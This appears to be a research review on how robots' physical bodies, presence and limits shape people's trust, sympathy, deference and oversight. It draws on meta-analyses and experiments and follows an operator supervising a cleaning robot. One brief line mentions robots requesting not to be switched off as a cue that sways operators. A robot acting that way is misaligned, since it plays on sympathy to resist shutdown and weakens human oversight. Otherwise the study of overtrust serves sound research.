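# How physical bodies and human-like limits affect people's trust in robots and other autonomous agents

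## What trust, sympathy, deference and oversight mean here

Human-robot interaction research studies how people perceive, work with and respond to robots. One of its older questions is whether people treat an embodied agent (an autonomous system that acts through a physical body, such as a robot or a driverless car) differently from software on a screen. According to the embodiment hypothesis, a body strengthens people's social responses to a machine, but the evidence conflicts. A related question is how a robot's limits affect those responses. Robots move at finite speed, run down their batteries and stop at red lights, and people, who live under similar limits, may respond to a robot more as they would to a colleague. Both questions matter for safety because people supervise many of these machines, and a supervisor who is too confident in a robot, or too sorry for it, could leave it running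 when it should stop. The vocabulary comes partly from studies of autopilots and factory controls and partly from philosophy, and researchers use it inconsistently.

An operator is a person responsible for supervising an agent and able to correct or stop it. For example, an operator on the evening shift in an office building might supervise a slow cleaning robot that has ten rooms to finish. By nine o'clock it has cleaned four and is stuck under a radiator in the fifth, its wheels still turning. The operator is standing in the doorway, so the robot is physically present to her. If she were watching by camera from another building, the robot would still be embodied but not physically present to her. She may expect it to finish the list anyway. She may find it endearing or feel sorry for it. She may think it is trying hard, which is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings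 or intentions to something that is not human. Or she may suppose that it knows better than she does which corners still need work. People do not clearly separate these reactions in ordinary talk, nor do researchers in a fair number of studies.

### Trust, reliance and liking

Trust is a person's expectation that an agent will do what is needed when the person is at risk if it does not. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the usual reference, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". If nobody minds whether the rooms get cleaned, the operator is not vulnerable, and her view of the robot is an opinion rather than trust. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks that people run in experiments with robots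 into four kinds: depending on a robot of unknown competence, giving it personal information, playing a game for money with it, and working close to a large, heavy one. The operator faces the first, and if the robot weighs 200 kilograms she also faces the last, which a program on a screen does not pose.

Reliance is what the person does, such as sending the robot into a room, accepting its log entry that the room is clean, or not going to look. Lee and See put trust in the middle of a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator with three other floors to watch may rely on a robot she distrusts, and one who trusts it may still mop by hand because starting the robot takes longer.

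People who say they trust automation more tend to use it only slightly more. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected correlations between trust ratings and automation use from published experiments. The average was r = .15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. Single results ranged from −.23 to .71, but the .71 came from an experiment with six participants, so some of that spread is surely noise. Because the average compares different people, it does not rule out a stronger link within one person, whose trust and use may well change together as a machine gets better or worse. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

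This evidence comes from automation in general, but a similar gap appears with robots. In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) showed 106 people videos of a human hand, a five-fingered robot hand or a three-fingered gripper pointing at one of two boxes. They tracked the viewers' eyes and found that viewers looked ahead to the indicated box for the human hand and the five-fingered robot hand, but not for the gripper. Viewers' trust ratings were not directly associated with whether they used the cue. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing what an operator does.

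Liking is also different from trust, though it is reflected in trust ratings. In the same experiment, likability and perceived intelligence were the strongest predictors of how much people said they trusted the hand. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) describes earlier work in which gestures and expressiveness made robots more likeable and people more eager to interact with them again, even though the robots' mistakes spoiled the task. Some researchers account for this by splitting trust into a cognitive part, which concerns competence and is close to trust as an expectation, and an affective part, which is an emotional bond and closer to liking. In an experiment by Manor and colleagues, which *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) describes, a more competent robot earned more cognitive trust but no more affective trust.

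### Calibrated trust and overtrust

Lee and See argue that how much people trust an agent matters less than whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the agent's actual reliability in the situation. Overtrust exceeds that reliability and leads to misuse, such as leaving a machine alone in conditions it cannot handle. When trust falls short of the agent's reliability, which is called distrust, people reject a machine that would have helped.

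Suppose the operator expects the robot to clean 99% of rooms correctly, but it actually cleans 90% correctly. She expects one bad room in a hundred and gets one in ten. If failures are independent, she should expect a ten-room shift to go entirely right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), but it does so only about 35% of the time (0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.349). Something is wrong on roughly two shifts out of three, and she sees little reason to check. An operator who expected 70% would make the opposite mistake, looking for three bad rooms per shift when there is usually one or none.

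If the robot had actually achieved 99%, the first operator's trust would have been calibrated. So when an experiment shows that a body raises trust, we can't tell whether the increase is harmful or beneficial without comparing the new level of trust with what the robot can do.

An average success rate can also hide overtrust. Suppose the building has eight bare-floored rooms, which the robot gets right 95% of the time, and two rooms with rugs, which it gets right 70% of the time. Its overall rate is 90%. An operator who expects 90% everywhere is calibrated over the shift but overtrusts the robot by 20 points in the two rooms where she ought to check its work. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. They argue that trust should follow the machine's capability in a particular function and at a particular moment, including when a change in conditions makes it less capable. They also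 ask for resolution, meaning that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust.

Lee and See name three kinds of information that her expectation could rest on: the machine's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. The operator gets a vivid impression of the process from the doorway, as she watches the robot follow the skirting board and back away from chair legs. She learns little about its performance unless somebody has kept count of the rooms it finishes.

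### Sympathy without confidence

Sympathy is concern for an agent's supposed welfare or wishes. Empathy is grasping or sharing what another being seems to feel, and it need not include concern. In *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, Quick (2022) separates three senses of empathy that robot researchers tend to mix up. An operator watching a robot spin its wheels has cognitive empathy if she infers that it is "frustrated" but feels nothing herself. She has affective empathy if she feels some frustration too. She has basic empathy, a sense Quick takes from the phenomenologists Edith Stein and Max Scheler, if she sees the robot as struggling without having to infer it.

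Quick defines sympathy as a response to another's bad situation that includes some empathy, a feeling *for* the other, and three judgements: that the trouble is serious, that the sufferer is not to blame (or has a good excuse), and that the sufferer or its suffering matters. Sympathy brings a motive to help, whether or not it shows. The operator can sympathise with a robot without believing that it suffers, as long as it appears to suffer and she thinks suffering is bad. Because sympathy depends on blame, she should sympathise more easily with a robot tangled in a cable that a colleague left on the floor than with one that has driven under the same radiator for the third night running, unless she does not think of machines as blameworthy.

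This definition is demanding, and a brief feeling of pity might not meet it, but it helps show that some studies of empathy for robots may have measured sympathy instead. Quick points to a 2009 experiment in which Riek and colleagues said they were measuring empathy for robots, but asked people how sorry they felt for the protagonist of a film clip. Scores on a standard empathy questionnaire did not predict the answers, as one might expect if the question was about sympathy. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) also classifies "feeling sorry for the robot" as empathy, although five of its participants objected that empathy did not describe their attitude. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people watched videos of humans mistreating robots. One viewer admitted to feeling bad "irrationally" for a spider-like machine, while another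 thought it was no big deal because the robot could not feel pain. The study calls the first reaction empathy, but sympathy is the better word.

A person can feel sorry for a robot without thinking it competent, and low competence may even increase sympathy. *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002) proposes that people judge social groups mainly on warmth and competence, and that they pity groups they see as warm but not competent. That research concerned human groups. Mandl, Bretschneider and colleagues (2022), in *Embodied Digital Technologies*, applied the model to pictures of robots and found that the more human-like the robot, the *less* competent people judged it. They did not test whether people pitied those robots. Still, the model gives a reason to expect that the robot stuck at the radiator would lose people's trust but gain their sympathy, since getting stuck is evidence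 that it is unreliable and also a misfortune that makes people want to help.

### Deference

Deference means letting the agent's judgement, or its apparent will, replace one's own. The operator defers to the robot's judgement if she sees crumbs in room four but closes the door because the robot has logged the room as clean. She defers to its apparent will if she leaves it running past midnight because it seems to want to finish.

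Philosophers have written mostly about judgement. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines a strong view he calls AI preemptionism, on which the output of a reliably superior system should replace the user's own reasons instead of adding to them. The argument for it is the track record. If the machine is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion risks making the result worse. Lange rejects this, partly because opaque systems show few signs of failure, such as hesitation, that would warn a user off. He would have people defer by default but hold back in four cases: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system has shown bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. An operator who saw someone spill coffee in room two after the robot left it has evidence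 of this last sort. (A robot under a radiator does at least fail visibly. A badly mopped floor with a "clean" entry in the log does not.)

Deferring in action does not require belief. *Why You Ought to Defer* (Pearlman and Williams, 2022), a paper about moral testimony between people, distinguishes epistemic deference, which is believing something because one trusts the speaker, from actional deference, which is acting on what the speaker said, with or without trust. The distinction also applies to machines. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* describes work in which participants rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy than a working one, yet more than half followed odd requests from a robot, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. An experiment that records only compliance cannot distinguish outright deference from reliance after careful thought,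 because in both cases the person acts without checking.

Sympathy does not entail deference either. The operator may free the robot, feel sorry for it, and still put it in the cupboard with six rooms unfinished. Quick cites a harsher case, Bartneck and Hu's 2008 version of the Milgram obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. Participants showed compassion for the robot and still gave it the maximum voltage. Sympathy for a hapless machine should even reduce deference to its judgement, because *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes people as deferring on hard problems to whatever they perceive as more capable than themselves. The same limit does not apply to deference to a machine's apparent will, since people can give way to a wish without thinking the wisher clever.

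### Shared constraints

A shared constraint is a limit or duty that binds a machine much as it binds a person. The cleaning robot has physical limits, such as a top speed, a battery and a body that gets stuck. It also has a duty to clean the ten rooms, as a human cleaner might. Other machines have to follow rules, as when a driverless car keeps to the speed limit or a delivery robot queues for a lift.

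These differences affect what an observer can reasonably conclude. A robot that crawls may be unable to go faster, so an observer can't tell from its slowness whether it will behave well. If a car could speed but doesn't, that is some evidence of how its makers designed it to drive. A list of chores gives a robot an apparent goal, so switching it off after room five looks like an interruption.

"Shared constraint" groups findings from separate literatures and is not an established experimental variable. A result about slow movement does not transfer to speed limits. Even a simple manipulation changes several things at once. A slower robot may look more laborious and less capable, and it also gives the person more time to watch. Software also has finite speed and queues, but its users seldom have to move around it while it works.

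### What oversight asks of the operator

Oversight means watching an agent, judging its behaviour, and correcting, stopping or reporting it when needed. For example, when a robot misses a rug, its operator has to notice, judge whether this is a minor flaw or a fault, intervene once a fault seems likely enough, and then report it. The probability of a fault at which she intervenes is her stopping threshold.

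Lee and See open their review with two accidents in which the people in charge did not step in. Pilots who trusted their autopilot let it crash an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. That length of time suggests that the crew failed to notice the problem long before they had to decide whether to step in. People who trust automation more may well monitor it less. Patton puts the average correlation between trust and monitoring at −.31, but that average comes from two experiments, one with 35 participants and one with six.

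Reporting is the easiest of these tasks to skip. If the operator re-mops the two rooms with rugs without reporting it, the log will list ten clean rooms, and the next operator will assume the robot can clean rooms with rugs.

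## Theories of why people respond socially to machines

People can thank a cleaning robot, scold it or feel bad about leaving it under a radiator without believing that it has feelings. Psychologists have several explanations for this, which differ on whether people are following a habit or trying to make sense of the machine, and on how the machine's body and its limits should affect their response.

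### The media equation

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed that people apply social rules to machines by habit, an idea known as the media equation or "computers are social actors". A small social cue from a machine, such as words on a screen or a turn taken in a conversation, triggers a rule that the person learned with other people, and the person follows it without asking whether it fits. In the best-known demonstration, Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave kinder ratings when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one, much as they soften criticism to someone's face.

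People showed this politeness towards ordinary desktop computers, so the media equation does not require a body. A moving robot gives more social cues than a text box and might trigger more social rules, but the theory gives no reason to expect a sudden increase in social responses once a machine can move. The theory is also vague about how people respond to a machine's limits. An operator could show a slow robot the patience she owes a slow colleague, or the irritation she actually feels towards one. The theory is more specific about fault reports, predicting that she should file kinder ones on the robot's own touchscreen than on her phone.

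### Do people treat machines as people?

Taken literally, the media equation means that people treat an agent as they would treat a person in the same role. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, using 162 studies in which people interacted with a human or an artificial partner. The two partners played the same role equally well and differed at most in voice and appearance. The agents included chatbots, virtual humans and robots, some of them controlled by a hidden person.

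The meta-analysis used 468 effect sizes from 146 of the studies. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A negative value means a lower score with an agent than with a human. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the confidence interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant.

| Response | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval | Studies |
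|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Perceived social presence | −0.284 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.352 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Perceived competence | −0.457 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Agency attributed to partner | −0.705 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Responsibility attributed to partner | −0.511 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
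| Behavioural trust | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Subjective trust | −0.109 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Social alignment (e.g. taking advice, moving in time) | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Sense of one's own control | 0.010 | −0.14 to 0.16 | 9 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.025 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Task performance | 0.008 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
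| Partner's relational qualities (e.g. rapport) | −0.157 | −0.40 to 0.09 | 17 |
| Pleasantness of feelings | −0.226 | −0.57 to 0.12 | 10 |
| Emotional arousal | −0.087 | −0.34 to 0.17 | 6 |
| Satisfaction | 0.085 | −0.12 to 0.29 | 19 |
| Wish to interact again | 0.105 | −0.10 to 0.31 | 6 |
| Naturalness | −0.368 | −1.24 to 0.50 | 5 |
| Enjoyment | −0.182 | −0.69 to 0.32 | 7 |
| Workload | −0.157 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 5 |
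| Task engagement | −0.063 | −0.31 to 0.19 | 10 |

People are less generous to artificial agents than to other people, so the claim that people treat machines as they treat people is not literally true. In dictator games, for instance, where one player alone decides how to split a sum of money, people shared less with agents. If prosocial behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect size of *g* = −0.648 means that about 74% of people paired with a human behaved more prosocially than the average person paired with an agent.

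The claim has more support on trust, though some of the non-significant results are more informative than others. For behavioural trust, measured by the risks people took on their partner, the data are about 13 times more likely if there is no difference between agents and humans than if there is one. For subjective trust, which is what people reported feeling, that ratio is below three, so a modest difference is still possible. The estimated difference for naturalness is almost as large as the one for moral engagement, but it comes from five studies with very different results, so its lack of significance is not evidence that agents and humans feel equally natural.

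Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value capable agents as much as humans for their usefulness but less for their own sake. A rival theory, the Threshold Model of Social Influence, may explain why. In this model, people react automatically in the same way to anything that behaves realistically enough, but their deliberate social responses are stronger when they believe they are dealing with a human. The model doesn't fully fit the findings, because taking a risk on a partner is also deliberate, and people did so about equally with agents and humans.

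Zhou and colleagues found that people rated physical agents well below equally capable humans on competence (*g* = −0.669) and virtual agents only a little below (−0.233). This difference may come from appearance rather than from having a body. The competence gap shrank to a non-significant −0.170 when agent and human looked alike, which is much easier to arrange on a screen than with a robot, and the analysis tested embodiment and appearance separately. Whether the agent was physical made no reliable difference to trust.

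The synthesis included only agents that performed as well as the humans, so it can't show how people respond to a machine that is slower or clumsier than a person. It also doesn't cover generative AI, because the search in February 2024 found no eligible study that used it. Most of the studies were single sessions in a laboratory or online, which are very different from an operator's repeated work with the same robot over many evenings.

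### Agency and experience

The widest gap in the table is in agency, one of two dimensions on which people seem to judge minds. In their account of mind perception, Gray, Gray and Wegner define agency as the capacity to plan and act, and experience as the capacity to feel, as in hunger, fear or pain. People judge the two separately. They hold a being responsible if they see agency in it, and they worry about harming it if they see experience in it. They typically credit robots with moderate agency and little experience.

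This suggests that a machine's limits involve a tradeoff much like the one in the stereotype model of warmth and competence. Getting stuck should make a robot seem less able to plan and act (agency) but may make it seem more able to feel (experience), so the operator would blame it less and pity it more.

Some evidence suggests that a robot can seem more able to feel without seeming much more able to think and act. In a pretest reported in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024), 75 people read about a robot called George, which was described as either able or unable to detect and show emotions. The emotional version raised ratings of George's capacity to feel from 1.48 to 3.25 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of its capacity to think and act barely differed (3.90 and 4.24). But the pretest varied George's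 emotional abilities, not its weaknesses, so it does not test the predicted trade-off.

Factors other than perceived feeling may also matter. *Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* describes an experiment in which 1,163 people judged 30,238 profiles of artificial entities that varied at random on 11 features. All 11 affected how wrong people thought it was to harm the entity.

### When people anthropomorphise

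Mind perception describes what people attribute to a machine but not when they do so. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo explain when with three factors: what people know about humans, their wish for company, and their wish to understand and control their surroundings. Seeing an agent as humanlike affects not only people's sympathy for it but also, as *Social Cognition Unbound* points out, whether it can influence them and whether they hold it accountable.

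People know themselves and other humans best, so they fall back on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it looks or moves like a person. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, asked 240 people about 22 targets, from rocks and sloths to hummingbirds, and found that a target seemed to have more of a mind the closer its speed was to a human's. They then showed 63 students films of robots, animations and action figures. The students saw more intention, thought and intelligence when the figures moved at human pace than when the same figures moved much faster or slower.

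A cleaning robot that moves much more slowly than a person should therefore seem to have less of a mind than one that moves at a person's pace. But the effect may have little to do with minds. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, showed people videos of human walkers and found that they judged those walking at an average speed more favourably in general than slow or fast walkers. If that holds for robots, people would judge a slow robot less favourably in general, whether or not they were thinking about its mind.

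The wish for company can also lead people to anthropomorphise. Chronically lonely people are more inclined to anthropomorphise pets and gadgets, and in experiments, people made to feel lonely described their pets as more humanlike. An operator working alone at night is more likely to see a robot as humanlike than one on a busy day shift, whatever the robot does.

The third factor, which the theory calls effectance motivation, makes faults important. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a driver who thinks nothing of a car that starts, but will "give it a mind" and get angry if it stays dead. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea in five studies. People anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when the experimenters made it seem less predictable or gave them an incentive to predict its behaviour correctly.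 In a sixth study, anthropomorphising a thing made it *appear* more predictable and understandable. An operator who decides that the robot is scared of rugs may therefore feel that she understands it, although she is no better at predicting which rug will stop it.

The theory predicts that steady slowness should make people see less of a mind in a robot, and that erratic failure should make them see more. A fault that occurs at the same radiator every night is predictable, so its effect should wear off. Waytz and colleagues note that the urge to understand a thing leads people to anthropomorphize it only if it brings a humanlike image to mind. People with technical knowledge can therefore understand a robot without anthropomorphizing it. A mechanic, for example, can explain its behavior as wheel slip.

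*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, a 2011 paper, links the motives for anthropomorphism to agency and experience. If the link holds, a lonely operator and a confused one may both treat a robot as having a mind but attribute different capacities to it.

### Minds made by harm

When the robotics company Boston Dynamics released footage of its staff kicking Spot, a robot dog, to show that it could keep its balance, some viewers were upset. *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) quotes one of them: "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong".

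According to the theory of dyadic morality, people understand any moral act in terms of an agent who intends it and a patient who feels it. On this account, someone who sees a man kick a robot has an agent but no patient, so they automatically credit the robot with a capacity for pain and, from there, with more mind in general. In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward and colleagues found in four experiments that people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a person in a vegetative state when someone intentionally harmed them. In a fifth experiment, people attributed less mind to conscious victims when someone harmed them.

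*Seeing the mind of robots* (Kuster and Swiderska, 2020), which used pictures and 253 participants, also found that harm increased perceived mind, but replications with robotic and humanlike avatars produced much smaller effects than the original study. Wieringa and colleagues suspected that wording had influenced the original result, because Ward and colleagues had described their robot as having "surprising emotional capabilities". They ran two preregistered experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, in which a robot named George was described as either having or lacking emotional abilities. George's caretaker either re-oiled its circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel.

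Harm raised the pain ratings slightly in both experiments. In the larger one, the average rose from 2.14 to 2.73 out of seven for the emotional George and from 1.34 to 1.57 for the unemotional George. Most people still disagreed that George could feel pain. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the wording does not explain why the original effect was so much larger.

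Harm did not raise overall ratings of George's mind in either experiment. Wieringa and colleagues split this null result into two opposing effects. Harm raised perceived pain, and people who saw more pain also saw more mind, which accounted for increases of 0.13 and 0.20 points. With pain held constant, harm lowered perceived mind by 0.18 and 0.21 points. The researchers suggest that people may react automatically to the victim and then reason their way out of that reaction, or deny the robot a mind to justify the harm. They could not test either idea. The positive effect deserves some caution because the pain and mind ratings came from the same questionnaire and are only correlated. Still, *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* reports a similar split for liking, in which harm made a robot more likeable through empathy but otherwise made it less likeable.

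Readers still condemned Dr Richardson. In the smaller experiment, they rated the stabbing 2.33 on a scale from "extremely wrong" (1) to "extremely right" (7), against 5.14 for the oiling. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people videos of the same abuse directed at a robot and at a human, and found no significant difference in how immoral it seemed. This seems to conflict with the gap in moral engagement that Zhou and colleagues found, but sharing money costs people something, while condemning a stranger in a video does not.

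The harm-made mind theory predicts little about a robot stuck under a radiator, because nobody intended to harm it. Helping the robot may matter more. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* extends the theory to kindness, with the helper as agent and the robot as patient, and examines whether perceiving more experience in the robot also makes people reluctant to do things like throw it away. An operator may have to free a stuck robot several times a shift, and on this account, those rescues could make her more attached to it.

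*Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* (2025), by the psychologist Cameron, the engineer Alan Wagner and colleagues, reviews research on how people empathize with robots and how engineers could build robots that elicit empathy. It also considers robots that seem to empathize with people, which the theories above largely ignore. The review leaves open whether empathy for robots makes sense, and whether practising on robots could make human empathy more reliable. It defines empathy as both sharing experiences and feeling compassion, combining the empathy and sympathy that Quick separates. If engineers can produce such feelings by design, an operator's concern for a robot may be better evidence of how its makers designed it than of its condition.

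### More worthy of care, less competent, or both

The theories make different predictions about how a limit changes an operator's view of a robot. According to mind perception theory, she judges agency and experience separately, so she can find the robot both less competent and more worthy of care. If the timescale halo extends to machines, she will rate a slow robot lower on every measure. Dyadic morality predicts that she will care more about the robot, but only after someone has hurt or helped it. The media equation predicts that people will treat a limited robot as they treat a colleague with similar limits, which varies. Two other cues complicate these predictions: visible effort, which people may take as a sign of good character, and a robot's requests not to be switched off.

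In the experiments with George, harm raised perceived pain but had no statistically significant direct effect on perceived agency. This is limited evidence that people may be able to pity a machine more without thinking it less able. However, damaging a robot's sensors with a scalpel is a poor substitute for studying an ordinary limit such as a flat battery. A proper test would impair the same robot to different degrees and ask the same people about both its competence and its capacity to suffer.

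The answer matters for oversight because an operator who only pities a stuck robot may free it and go home without checking the floor. She will check the floor if getting stuck also makes her think the robot is less competent.

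## Comparisons of physical robots with on-screen agents

*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) defines the embodiment hypothesis as the claim that a body measurably changes how people perceive a social interaction and how well they perform in it. The definition dates from a 2006 pilot experiment with 12 participants. It doesn't specify the direction of the effect, so a robot that people liked less because it had a body would also confirm the hypothesis. In practice, most researchers mean that a body makes people more engaged, more attentive or easier to persuade. On the media equation, a body need not make much difference, because people are polite even to desktop computers.

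### Presence and embodiment

Experiments on presence compare a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen, while experiments on embodiment compare a robot with an agent that has no body. A cleaning robot that its operator watches by camera has a body but is not present with her. A program that told human cleaners which rooms to clean would have no body. Many experiments change both presence and embodiment by comparing a robot in the room with an animated character on a monitor, so their results can't separate the two effects.

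In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, Leyzberg and colleagues separated the effect of a robot's physical presence from that of its visible body. They gave 100 people a set of puzzles under one of five conditions: no advice, random advice from a robot, or personalised advice from a voice, a video of the robot or the robot itself in the room. The robot in the room produced larger learning gains than the video, and those two conditions differed only in the robot's presence. It also produced larger gains than the voice, but the voice had neither a body nor a physical presence, so that comparison can't separate the two effects. The estimates are rough because each group had only about 20 people, and learning to solve puzzles is quite different from trusting a robot.

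Even when the robot is the same, moving it from the room to a screen makes it flat and usually smaller, makes its gestures harder to follow, and removes any chance of it bumping into someone.

### Evidence that presence matters

Bainbridge and colleagues tried to deal with the problem of gestures in a well-known 2011 experiment. People moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases. When the robot made the odd request to throw books away, people were more likely to comply if it was in the room. They also gave the robot more personal space when it was in the room. Another group watched a video feed with added three-dimensional information that made clear what the robot was pointing at. They still complied less than people in the room, so confusion about the gesture doesn't explain the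 difference.

Bainbridge and colleagues treated throwing away the books as a measure of trust, but participants could have complied without trusting the robot. They might have found it awkward to refuse the robot face to face, or assumed that the experimenters had planned the request. The stakes were also low, since a book can be taken back out of a bin, whereas later experiments had robots lead people through what looked like an emergency evacuation.

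Other experiments from the period had mixed results. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (2007), Powers, Kiesler and colleagues had either an on-screen agent or a robot interview people about their health. People who talked to the real robot remembered less of the conversation, perhaps because the novelty distracted them. But a year later, the same group reported that people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after getting health advice from a robot in the room than from a robot on video or an on-screen agent. If both results hold, a robot can change what people do without helping them remember what it told them.

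Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experimental works comparing robots in the room, robots on video and virtual characters. Robots in the room were more persuasive and were perceived more positively than either of the others. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. But people did not respond differently to a robot and a virtual character when both appeared on a screen. This suggests that a robot's physical body affects people's responses only when it is in the room with them. If so, an operator who watches a robot by camera should respond to it much as she would to an animation of one.

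Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 studies published between 2003 and 2017 and also found benefits to a physical body. It improved people's perceptions of an agent and could improve their performance, particularly when the robot was in charge of them or took orders from them.

There is much less evidence on sympathy, and the large reviews concentrate on other responses. Kwak and colleagues found that children empathized significantly more with a physical robot than with its on-screen counterpart, but a building's night staff may not react as the children did. *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* describes a procedure that reliably makes people feel empathy for a robot, and later researchers cite it as evidence that a body affects empathy.

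### Pooled results

In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (2025), a meta-analysis, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues combined effect sizes from experiments that compared a robot in the room with a similar robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found 77 relevant publications, but only 12 had usable data on anthropomorphism, 12 on social presence and 10 on engagement. The paper's total of 34 studies is the sum of these three numbers, so it may count a study twice if that study measured two responses. Social presence here means the feeling that an agent is a real social actor, which people can have about a character on a screen. Engagement means wanting to stay in contact with the agent during a task.

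The table gives the average correlation between a robot's form and people's responses, after Esterwood and colleagues removed outliers. Negative values most likely mean lower scores for robots on a screen or in virtual reality. *I*² is the share of the variation between studies that chance would not explain.

| Response | Studies | People | Mean *r* | 95% interval | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
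| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.015 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Anthropomorphism, screens only | 7 | 501 | −0.07 | −0.23 to 0.08 | 42% |
| Anthropomorphism, virtual reality only | 6 | 326 | −0.025 | −0.38 to 0.34 | 79% |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Social presence, screens only | 7 | 302 | −0.25 | −0.57 to 0.04 | 77% |
| Social presence, virtual reality only | 4 | 259 | −0.001 | −0.45 to 0.45 | 74% |
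| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% |
| Engagement, observed behaviour | 5 | 318 | −0.17 | −0.61 to 0.26 | 88% |
| Engagement, self-report | 5 | 146 | −0.08 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 22% |

None of these averages differs significantly from zero. Esterwood and colleagues conclude that robots on screens and in virtual reality are viable substitutes for physical ones in research, and that these results challenge the embodiment hypothesis.

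The substitution claim is reasonable for anthropomorphism, where the average effect is close to zero and the interval is fairly narrow. It is weaker for social presence. The correlation of −0.25 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between on-screen and physical robots, a medium-sized effect, and the interval runs from a very large advantage for the physical robot to a trivial disadvantage. With only seven small studies, we can't tell whether there is no difference or one that was estimated too imprecisely to detect. Three of the twelve studies of social presence were also removed as outliers, although Esterwood and colleagues report that putting them back made no significant difference.

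The high *I*² values also indicate that results varied between experiments. Individual correlations for social presence had a standard deviation of about 0.35 around their average of −0.12, so presence seems to help in some experiments and hurt in others. Esterwood and colleagues found that the type of display did not explain this variation. They suggest that researchers study when physical and on-screen robots differ instead of whether they do.

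That analysis did not pool results on trust, but a preprint on acceptance, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, did. It covers 30 studies with 1,944 participants and finds no significant effect of the robot's form on acceptance overall, or on attitude, trust, intention to use, enjoyment, anxiety or actual use taken separately. It reports an overall effect of r² = 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. A squared number can't be negative, so this is almost certainly a plain correlation of 0.07. The robot's form would then explain about 0.5% of the variation in acceptance, rather than 7%. Esterwood and colleagues make the same mistake, writing r² in their text for numbers that their tables label r.

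Read as a correlation, the acceptance result is more informative than the others, because even the upper end of its interval, 0.16, corresponds to only about a third of a standard deviation. The average effect of presence on acceptance is therefore small, if there is one. The preprint and Esterwood and colleagues' analysis share a method, a vocabulary and the slip, and both pool social presence. They probably draw on many of the same experiments, so this result is not a second, independent confirmation.

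### Why the reviews disagree

Li assessed the direction of each effect, and counting directions can give a different answer from averaging effect sizes. Suppose two experiments with 20 people each find a correlation of 0.3 in favour of the physical robot, and a third with 200 people finds a correlation of −0.1. Two of the three experiments favour the robot, but the average correlation weighted by sample size is about −0.03.

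Small samples can also exaggerate the advantage of physical robots. The studies that Esterwood and colleagues pooled had between 41 and 63 participants on average, depending on the response measured. An experiment with 25 people in each of two groups needs an observed difference of roughly 0.57 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. If the true difference were 0.3, fewer than one in five such experiments would detect it, and those that did would report a difference nearly twice the true size or larger. Experiments that show the same people both versions do better. If journals prefer significant results, a reader who counts published studies will see a strong and consistent advantage even when the true one is small. Esterwood and colleagues found no sign of such publication bias, but with about ten studies per response, their test could have missed all but severe bias.

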